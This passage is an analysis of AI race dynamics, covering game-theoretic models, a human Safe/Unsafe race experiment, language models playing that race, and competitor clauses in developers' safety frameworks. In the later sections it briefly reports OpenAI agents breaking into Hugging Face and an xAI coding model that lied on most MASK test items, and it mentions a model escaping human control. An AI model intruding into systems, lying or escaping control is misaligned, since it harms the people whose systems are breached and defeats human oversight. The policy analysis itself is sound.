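Additional teams also increase the danger in this model because they shrink the best team's average lead, and a team with a smaller lead can take fewer safety precautions without falling behind. With n teams, the best team's average lead over the second best is µ/(n + 1). If µ is 1, this is 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five.

The effect of information is less obvious. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases, in which the teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1:

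| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know nothing about it. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, so it weighs a small average gain against a certain increase in risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is right behind it has to cut safety a great deal. The last two columns show that knowing everyone's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader that can see it has a comfortable lead doesn't need to cut as much.

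The percentages assume that teams can trade away all of their safety for speed, so they are useful for comparison but not as forecasts. Adding teams can even lower the chance of disaster if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

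The finding about information counts against the hope that openness will solve the problem. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a different kind of information. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and they cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

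A firm in this model continues as long as the percentage gain in its profits from further progress exceeds the chance of disaster. If another month of development would add 4% to its profits while its rival stood still, the firm continues when the monthly risk is 1% or 2%, and is willing to stop at 4% if its rival stops too. A monopolist has no rival to pull ahead of, so the same month might add only 2% to its profits, and it would stop when the risk reached 2%. When the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race ends at a monthly risk between 2% and 4%. Neither firm continues past 4%, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and then stop too.

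If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, both tend to go further, and if the delay is long enough they may never stop. So what developers find out about each other seems to matter a lot. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, so they know how much they need to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, and can respond. An outside check that confirmed a pause without revealing anyone's capabilities would avoid much of the conflict between the two results.

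Trust matters too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, which is roughly what a holdout would be in a pause. If the suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster strikes, even if both are willing to stop. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster detection can even do harm when suspicion is moderate, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

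The suspicion may also be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that a belief in a race with China has taken hold in the United States, although China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

### Racing for a prize with negative value

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams always expect to gain something by winning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes firms that race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting to AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI.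 According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, the model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe development could end in catastrophe.

The main result is that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms devote more of them to speed and less to safety. For illustration, suppose an industry has 100 units of staff and computing power. Two firms with 50 units might each devote 30 to speed and 20 to safety. Five firms with 20 units might each devote 16 to speed and 4 to safety. The industry's total for speed rises from 60 to 80, while the winning firm's safety resources fall from 20 to 4. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

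Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. According to Dziuda, this is because a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose five firms are racing for a prize of 100, the chance of disaster is 30% whoever wins, and every firm would lose 300 in a disaster. A firm with a one-in-five chance of winning expects 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14 from the prize and −90 from the possible disaster, for a total of −76. If it drops out while the others continue, it still expects −90. Each firm would much prefer that nobody raced, which would give it 0, but as long as the others are racing, it does better by racing too.

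The size of the disaster does not affect that comparison. If each firm lost 3,000 in the disaster, racing would give −886 and dropping out −900, so the firm would still be better off by 14 if it raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the race to AGI. In its model, competitors deploy their systems as if the risk were not there, even though many people expect a sufficiently terrible risk to restrain them. Smaller disasters that serve as warnings do not change this as long as the winner still takes everything.

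This is about the strongest case for a developer that says a rival makes its own restraint futile. But it assumes that the chance of disaster is 30% whether or not the firm takes part. If the firm's participation raised that chance by more than about 4 percentage points, it would do better to drop out. If the disaster meant a loss of 3,000, half a percentage point would be enough. A firm's entry could easily have an effect of that size, for instance by making the others hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well, and that the gains from winning may be smaller than its supporters believe. More hopefully, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too.

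Economists disagree about whether more competitors always mean more danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last, and the others match it. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving firms more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms, which might have spent some of the extra resources on safety.

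### The most optimistic developer acts first

A developer can also omit a safeguard because it believes the safeguard is unnecessary. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose releasing a model without a certain safeguard would do net harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates this value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would release the model by mistake about 16% of the time. If five developers make independent estimates, the chance that at least one releases it is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. The chance rises because there are more developers who might be too optimistic, even if none of them is greedier or more careless than before.

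The most optimistic developer is also likely to release its model first, since it needs the least further testing to be convinced. The others then have to decide whether to keep a safeguard that already protects less than it did. A developer that still thinks the release was a mistake may reasonably conclude that holding back its own comparable model would now achieve little.

Developers could correct for this by requiring stronger evidence than each would need if it were the only developer. If all ten released only when their estimates were above 1, the chance of a harmful release would drop from 82% to 21%. They would lose little when releasing is actually a good idea. If the true value is 1, each developer has a 50% chance of estimating it above 1, and at least one of the ten almost certainly will.

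Sharing estimates would be better still. When the true value is −1, the average of ten independent estimates would be above zero less than 0.1% of the time. Information reduces the danger here because developers use it to correct their mistakes, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it increased the danger because they used it to find out how much risk they had to take. If developers all rely on the same tests, their errors will be similar, which weakens the curse but also means that sharing doesn't help much.

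### Warnings that rivals do not believe

Sharing estimates works only if developers believe each other, and competitors have good reason for doubt because a laboratory that warns of a danger may want its rivals to slow down while it catches up or moves further ahead. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting signs of danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

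The paper's first result is that laboratories fear losing their positions in the race, so they wait for a level of risk too high to be a useful trigger. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, although in economics hysteresis usually means that an effect persists after its cause has gone.

Suppose a safety project costs a laboratory 5 and would save it from a loss of 100 if the danger is real. Without a competitor, the laboratory should start the project once it thinks the danger is more than 5% likely. If starting first would also lose it a place in the race worth 35, it will wait until the danger is 40% likely, and so will its rival. Neither will respond to a warning that the danger is 30% likely, although both would gladly have acted together much earlier. Better detectors don't solve this, because the two laboratories may agree that the danger is 30% likely and still wait.

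The second result is that a laboratory can make its warning less persuasive by showing only its most alarming evidence. Suppose a laboratory runs ten independent tests, each of which gives an alarming result 50% of the time if a model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. A rival that initially thinks the model is 20% likely to be dangerous should raise its estimate to 56% after an alarming result on one test chosen in advance. But if the rival suspects that the laboratory ran all ten tests and published only the worst result, it should raise its estimate to just 28%, because even a safe model gives at least one alarming result in ten tests about 65% of the time.

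According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A leader with a large advantage discovers new dangers first, but its warnings are less credible because developers months behind have no comparable model on which to repeat its tests. Anthropic's findings about GLM-5.3 invite this kind of doubt because they concern a competitor's model. An independent institute that could test both companies' models would be easier to believe.

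### Does safety cost speed?

Most models of AI races assume that omitting safeguards gives a developer an advantage. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early example, careful developers incur an extra cost and progress more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* calls the willingness to sacrifice safety for an advantage a central assumption of its argument, and cites others who have argued for it.

Testing provides some evidence that developers can gain by omitting safeguards. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, citing the Financial Times, says that OpenAI gave evaluators only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called the change reckless. Faster, automated tests could explain part of the difference, but OpenAI would still gain from releasing a model months earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise expects that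 developers who delay a model for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

Some safeguards delay a developer much more than others. Many estimates put the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a leader that spent six months on testing when its competitors didn't might lose most of its lead. A pause delays development for its full length. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests takes staff and computing power, and probably annoys some customers, but doesn't have to delay a release by months. The assumption is therefore most accurate for pacing and long evaluations, and least accurate for safeguards that developers can build while they work on the model.

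Some safety work also makes a product better, since an AI system that deletes a customer's files or ignores instructions is hard to sell. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected to Armstrong and colleagues' model by arguing that teams may have to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world.

Suppose that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race lose no speed from the first 0.5 of safety, because an AI without it would not work well enough to win. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can then choose a safety level of 0.7, because the second team could not overtake even by giving up every precaution that slows it down. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%, which is a large improvement but hardly a solution. Customers and the public don't always need the same kind of safety. A model that follows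 instructions more reliably, for example, is also more useful to somebody with bad intentions.

The other models depend on this assumption in different ways. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms must choose between speed and safety only because both use the same scarce resources. If safety work also brought AGI closer, a new competitor would give the other firms less reason to abandon it. The hysteresis trap would disappear if starting a safety project did not set a laboratory back in the race. Fudenberg and Koh make the most extreme version of the assumption, because the only way to reduce risk in their model is to stop.

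### Does the first to arrive take most of the prize?

In the current market, a lead apparently doesn't last long. Competitors have matched leading models within months, and a company that releases first has to release again soon to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues are instead concerned with a first AI so powerful that it ends the race. It is much harder to judge from chatbot sales whether such an AI is possible and whether its owner could keep the advantage. A developer also can't always justify omitting a safeguard from an ordinary product by pointing to a decisive final prize.

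In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity is lower if the losers share in the winner's success, and the leader can take more precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses their model to study one such arrangement, in which companies promise in advance to share extraordinary profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that took nothing from its rival by advancing would stop about where a monopolist would. That may still be too late for the public, since a monopolist weighs the danger only against its own profits.

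Going second can even be an advantage. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that companies deploy too early when the first mover gains an advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But they also find that a company may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments. If all of them do that, the problem is too little deployment rather than a race to deploy.

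### Who bears the harm?

The models differ most on who bears the harm. In *To regulate or not*, the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety procedures. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster reduces every team's payoff to zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes harm that is spread out, delayed or hard to trace, which companies have less reason to prevent because they don't pay for it.

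A developer that bears all the harm itself has a strong reason to be careful, whatever its competitors do. If the harm falls on all developers alike, it can have no effect on the decision to race, as in the example with five firms. If it falls mainly on outsiders, even a monopolist will take too much risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into the developer's impatience, the harm it causes to others, and the contest for the prize. Sharing the prize would weaken the contest but would not make a developer bear the harm it causes to others.

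Some people think that markets already reward safety through customers, courts and reputation. One good piece of evidence for this view is that leading developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, pay for outside tests and try to protect their weights even when several of them are almost level. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts almost no safety in that position, because Δ/e is close to zero. Either these developers have motives other than winning, or some of their safeguards cost less or earn more than the model allows.

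Customers mainly reward safeguards that protect them. A hospital choosing a model will want to know whether it leaks patient records. The hospital has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger in another country with a pathogen, particularly if the stranger can get that help elsewhere. Such safeguards can still earn a developer some business, since buyers may take a company's public precautions as a sign that it is careful in general.

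Liability could do more, within limits. Suppose that omitting a safeguard is worth 10 to a developer and adds a 1% chance of causing 5,000 in damage to others, an expected harm of 50. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, it would keep the safeguard. If victims could trace only a tenth of the damage back to it, it would expect to pay 5 and would omit the safeguard. It would also omit the safeguard under full liability if its assets were worth only 800, because it could lose no more than that and its expected loss would be 8. So liability should work best for harms that are traceable and not too large, but the race models are mostly about other harms.

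The unilateralist's curse would remain even if safety cost nothing, developers shared the prize and each paid for all the harm it caused. Developers would then have every reason to judge the risks correctly, but the one that underestimated them most would still release first.

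## How do people behave when safety costs them ground in a race?

The race models assume that developers calculate their best response to one another, which real people may not do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play companies competing to develop a technology. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished.

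### A race for two pounds

Participants played in anonymous pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice, earnings and position. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races should last nine rounds on average.

In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The main reward was a prize of 100 points, worth £2, for whoever had taken the most steps by the end. Players who tied split it.

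Winners and tied players, but not losers, could also suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20% chance of a setback.

The table shows what players could expect to earn in an average race if they never changed their choice:

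| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe earns more points whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the table is that of an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice. But players could switch between rounds, which makes safety harder to sustain. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that player has a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

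From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and it differed modestly from the other two. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk to matter, and measured them beforehand by having each person pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The gamble a person picked did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

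People responded to the risk much less than the payoffs would suggest. When the risk was 10%, they still chose Safe more than a third of the time, although Unsafe usually paid more. They chose Unsafe more than half the time when the risk was 90%, even though two players who always chose Safe would have earned over eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe.

### Copying a rival and catching up

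The clearest pattern in the data is that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so, with a 50% chance rising to about 70%. Some of this may not be copying, because some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. Another analysis, planned in advance, allowed each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. For players who had last chosen Safe, the association was then less than half as strong and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

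The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. A player's position also depends partly on earlier choices, since players who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead.

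The finding that holds up best is about careful players who are losing ground, which is also the case that matters most for developers. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so confirming them will take a new experiment. The paper recommends reducing competitive pressure. That may be good advice, but everyone in the experiment had a rival and competed under the same rules. Because the pressure never varied, the experiment can't show how much difference reducing it would make.

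### A population that learns by imitation

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which each player has one of four strategies. Two are always Safe and always Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, and differ only in whether they open with Safe or Unsafe. Players occasionally compare their earnings with someone else's and may adopt that person's strategy. If the other strategy earns f(A) and their own earns f(B), they switch with probability

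1 / (1 + exp[−β(f(A) − f(B))]).

The number β determines how much earnings affect whether players switch strategies. When β is zero, players switch half the time regardless of what they would gain. Players also occasionally pick a strategy at random.

When β is 2, players nearly always adopt a more profitable strategy. At a maximum risk of 10%, the dominant strategy is then Always Unsafe. At 60%, it is to start Unsafe and then copy the other player, and at 90%, it is to start Safe and then copy. The predicted rates of Unsafe play at these three risk levels are about 99%, 98% and 2%, far from the 64%, 56% and 56% observed in the experiment.

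The best match comes from lowering β to 0.01 and having players pick strategies at random 5% of the time. A player who could gain 50 points by switching then does so 62% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. The model reproduces the direction of the differences between the groups. But an even mix of its four strategies would already produce 50% Unsafe play, so getting near 56% is not impressive.

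The model also shows that losing the race can be better than winning it. In a nine-round race at 90%, a player who opens with Safe and then copies an always-Unsafe rival finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points, while the winner can expect only 11.8 after allowing for the setback. A developer could not count on this advantage with a dangerous AI system, because a disaster caused by the winner might harm the losers as well.

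### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player race, each against itself. They also reanalysed the human data and reproduced the main results almost exactly.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Rates for the AI models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was closest to people's, at 54%, but it seems to have made its choices differently. In a statistical model that predicted each next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost always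 at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

People also differed far more from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted all the players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 always followed one of two. The model's lack of variety is a serious problem for simulating a weakest-link safeguard, where one unusual developer can decide the result. Even if the model matched people's average behavior, five copies of it would be much more likely than five different executives to all keep a safeguard or all drop it.

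Two of the OpenAI models also played in races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew. This is a weak test of the theories that predict more danger with more competitors, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies.

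Describing a company's executive in the prompt as very risk-tolerant rather than very risk-averse raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk tolerance had almost no connection with their choices. Simulating the heads of real laboratories this way would mostly reproduce the personalities the prompt assigned them.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of the questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a move changed the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. When the researchers retold the same game as different stories, the model played Unsafe between zero and about 33% of the time, depending on the story. Larger models may well understand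 the game better, but sensible-looking moves are not enough to show that they do.

### Why pairs succeed where crowds fail

An Unsafe choice in these races gains ground at the rival's expense. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied a weakest-link game without that temptation. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received, in dollars,

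0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10. Students gained nothing by undercutting the others, since choosing 6 while everyone else chose 7 reduced a student's pay to $1.20. The students could not talk, and after each round they normally learned only the lowest number chosen in the group.

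Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that group size had a large effect on effort. In groups of 14 to 16, 72% of students had dropped to the lowest effort within ten rounds. In pairs that stayed together, 90% of students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When students changed partners every round, their efforts drifted without a clear trend. Having only one partner was therefore not enough. Keeping the same partner also seems to have mattered, because it made it worth choosing a high effort to encourage the other.

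The effect of group size follows the same arithmetic as in the assurance game with ten developers. Suppose a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is worthwhile with one partner if that partner is more than 50% likely to choose 7, but with 15 others, each has to be more than about 95% likely to do so.

Van Huyck and colleagues also tried making effort free. In that version, 84% of the students chose 7 immediately and 96% had done so by the fifth round, so they understood the game. When the cost returned, though, 84% dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. If developers behaved similarly, a government that paid for their safety tests for a year could not count on them to keep testing once the money stopped.

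Economists disagree about how common such failures are. Later experiments found several ways to prevent or reverse them. One is to let players send messages before they choose, since assurances can be enough when nobody gains by undercutting the others. Another is to start with a small group and add members gradually, so newcomers join people who have a record of high effort.

Showing players everyone's choices, rather than only the lowest, can also help, because they can then see that most of the group is trying and only one or two members are holding it back. But it isn't reliable on its own. Van Huyck and colleagues tried it in a few sessions, and Crawford concludes from their comparison that it would have made little difference.

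### From students to chief executives

The few companies that can build a frontier model know each other, compete repeatedly and can talk. These conditions should help players coordinate in the weakest-link game, which is probably the better guide to safeguards that hardly slow a developer down, such as trained refusals. If these companies wanted a common standard for refusals, they could plausibly reach one and keep it.

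Long evaluations and pauses are more like the race. A promise to stay Safe is less reliable there, because a player whose rival trusts the promise may do best by breaking it once. This is particularly true for a company that believes the next model will decide the contest. Players in the race also saw every Unsafe choice as soon as the round ended, but a developer may not learn for months, if ever, that a rival skipped a safeguard.

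The rates from the race, including the 56%, are almost no evidence of how often a laboratory would omit a safeguard, because the stakes were so small. Participants could earn a bonus of at most £5, and with so little to lose, many may have chosen partly out of curiosity or boredom. Executives with billions at stake would presumably calculate more carefully, which could make them more reckless than the participants when the risk is low and more cautious when it is high.

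The participants also risked only their own money. An executive might be far more careful with strangers' lives than an anonymous player is with a £2 prize, or less careful if the company would never have to pay for the harm. Executives also answer to investors who want speed and employees who may resign over safety, and the participants had neither. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing whether monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown would stop players from copying each other's Unsafe choices. Adding bystanders who lose money when a player has a setback would be at least as useful.

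## Does a developer drop a safeguard when a rival lacks it?

People in the race experiment were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Several AI developers have reserved the right to respond to each other in much the same way. Their safety frameworks, which are published rules about which capabilities require which safeguards, contain competitor clauses that let the developer relax a safeguard because a rival lacks it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found explicit or implied clauses of this kind at six or more of the thirteen organizations that had published a framework by October 2025. Their paper, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, was written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London.

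### Marginal risk

Competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. Absolute risk is the baseline risk plus the added risk.

Suppose a group trying to make a biological weapon has a 1% chance of success without AI, 5% with one unguarded model, and 5.5% with two equally capable ones from different developers. If either developer withdrew its model, the chance would fall by only half a percentage point. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of half a point, although together they have added 4.5 points. If they measured against a world without AI, each would have to report at least 4 points.

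Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, partly because the absolute risk of rare catastrophes is hard to estimate. But they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline instead of, for example, human performance or the models available in some past year. Other industries rarely do this. European transport rules compare a new system with the existing state of the art, but only to ensure the new one is no more dangerous. An aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut its precautions because a competitor had caused more deaths.

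### The clauses at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a type of capability if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability of that type (OpenAI's two levels of dangerous capability) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would have to confirm rigorously that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

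The trigger applies even when a rival has developed a system but not released it. The reasoning behind the trigger doesn't cover that case, because misusers can't switch to an unreleased system unless somebody steals it.

The second condition should make any use of the clause visible, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced one. The clause may not last in this form, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It was tightening its safeguards at the time, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and its upcoming model Astra approached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was adding safeguards earlier in development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring required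 about 20% more computing power.

Google's clause is looser. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, and it may consider how capable and well protected other public models are. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google assumes that its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker protection against theft than it recommends, if that protection at least matches what others apply to similar models. The clause does not require Google to announce that it has used either provision or to stay more careful than the rival. The comparison is only one consideration in an internal assessment, so outsiders could hardly tell whether it had ever been decisive.

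Google's February 2025 version was more openly conditional. It said Google's adoption of the full set of protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Google removed that sentence seven months later.

Under the framework Meta published in February 2025, a model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Meta promises to stop developing a critical model if it cannot reduce the risk, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But read literally, the definition means that if two developers had equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because the scenario could occur with the other one. Meta would not need to drop its strictest rules in that case, because they would never have applied. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta uses the definition in practice.

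xAI is not listed among the companies with a competitor clause. Its framework of August 2025 relied on numerical limits instead, including a ban on deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. Gallagher describes this case and two others in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks such policies. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics thought its framework clearly required, and said the wording was ambiguous. Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system the same month and pointed to safety tests of an older model, though it later said it had also run new ones.

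In Gallagher's account, none of the three companies defended itself by citing a rival's weaker safeguards. Rivalry may well have been part of the motive, but vague wording and control over their own assessments gave them enough freedom without a competitor clause.

### Three judgments about a rival

To use a competitor clause properly, a developer has to get three things right, and Williams and colleagues think each is difficult. First, it must establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability. Developers struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards before determining whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete or exaggerated.

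Next, the developer must establish that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and others, such as measures taken before release, are hard to see from outside. Two companies can also achieve the same protection by different methods. A mistake at either of these steps can make relaxing a safeguard look more acceptable than it is, and commercial pressure makes such mistakes more likely. Even an unbiased developer that got each of the three judgments right 80% of the time, independently, would get all three right only about half the time.

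The last judgment is that relaxing the safeguard would leave the total risk about the same. For misuse, this is true only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from having both. Having both would often help them, because one model may be good at a part of the task that the other does badly. Casual misusers may never look for the rival's model. In the earlier example with five providers, a second provider that dropped its filters would raise the number of successful misusers from 468 to 601.

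The case for relaxing a safeguard because a rival lacks it is much weaker for accidents than for misuse. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second that does the same harms more people, because it has its own users. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is about 2%, and possibly more if they could help each other. Google's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists rivals' models as a consideration for misuse, but not for deploying models that could greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI's clause covers every capability its framework tracks, including AI self-improvement, where the case for relaxing a safeguard is weakest.

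A court might also reject a developer's argument that dropping a safeguard made no difference because a rival lacked it. Williams and colleagues compare the developers to the owners of five asbestos mines that employed the same worker, where exposure at any two would have made him ill. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway from exposure at the other mines, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable. A company that had introduced a safeguard and later dropped it would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

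The brief mainly recommends that nobody treat competitor clauses as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. It does not call for a ban on them, and it leaves specific proposals for companies and governments to later briefs.

### Six steps of 10%

Developers could make all three judgments correctly and still lower standards a long way. One developer might accept 10% more risk than the industry's original standard because a rival's conduct makes the addition look negligible. A second might then take the first as its baseline and accept another 10%, and so on. After six steps, the accepted risk would be 1.1^6 = 1.77 times the original, and the six developers would on average accept 41% more risk than the original standard. If each took another turn, the level would rise to 3.1 times the original, although no developer had accepted more than 10% above the previous level.

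Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, because each step may be too small for anyone to notice. They also describe a faster version, in which a single defector leads many companies to lower their safeguards at once.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit the process, but the rival would set that limit. If the least careful developer accepted twice the original risk, the others could make seven successive increases of 10%, reaching 1.95 times the original risk, before an eighth took them past that developer. A fixed baseline would be a better limit. If every developer had to measure its increase from the original standard, six developers that each allowed themselves 10% would all end up at 1.1 times the original risk.

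### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known change of policy is Anthropic's. In September 2023 it published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its central pledge, as summarized in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable.

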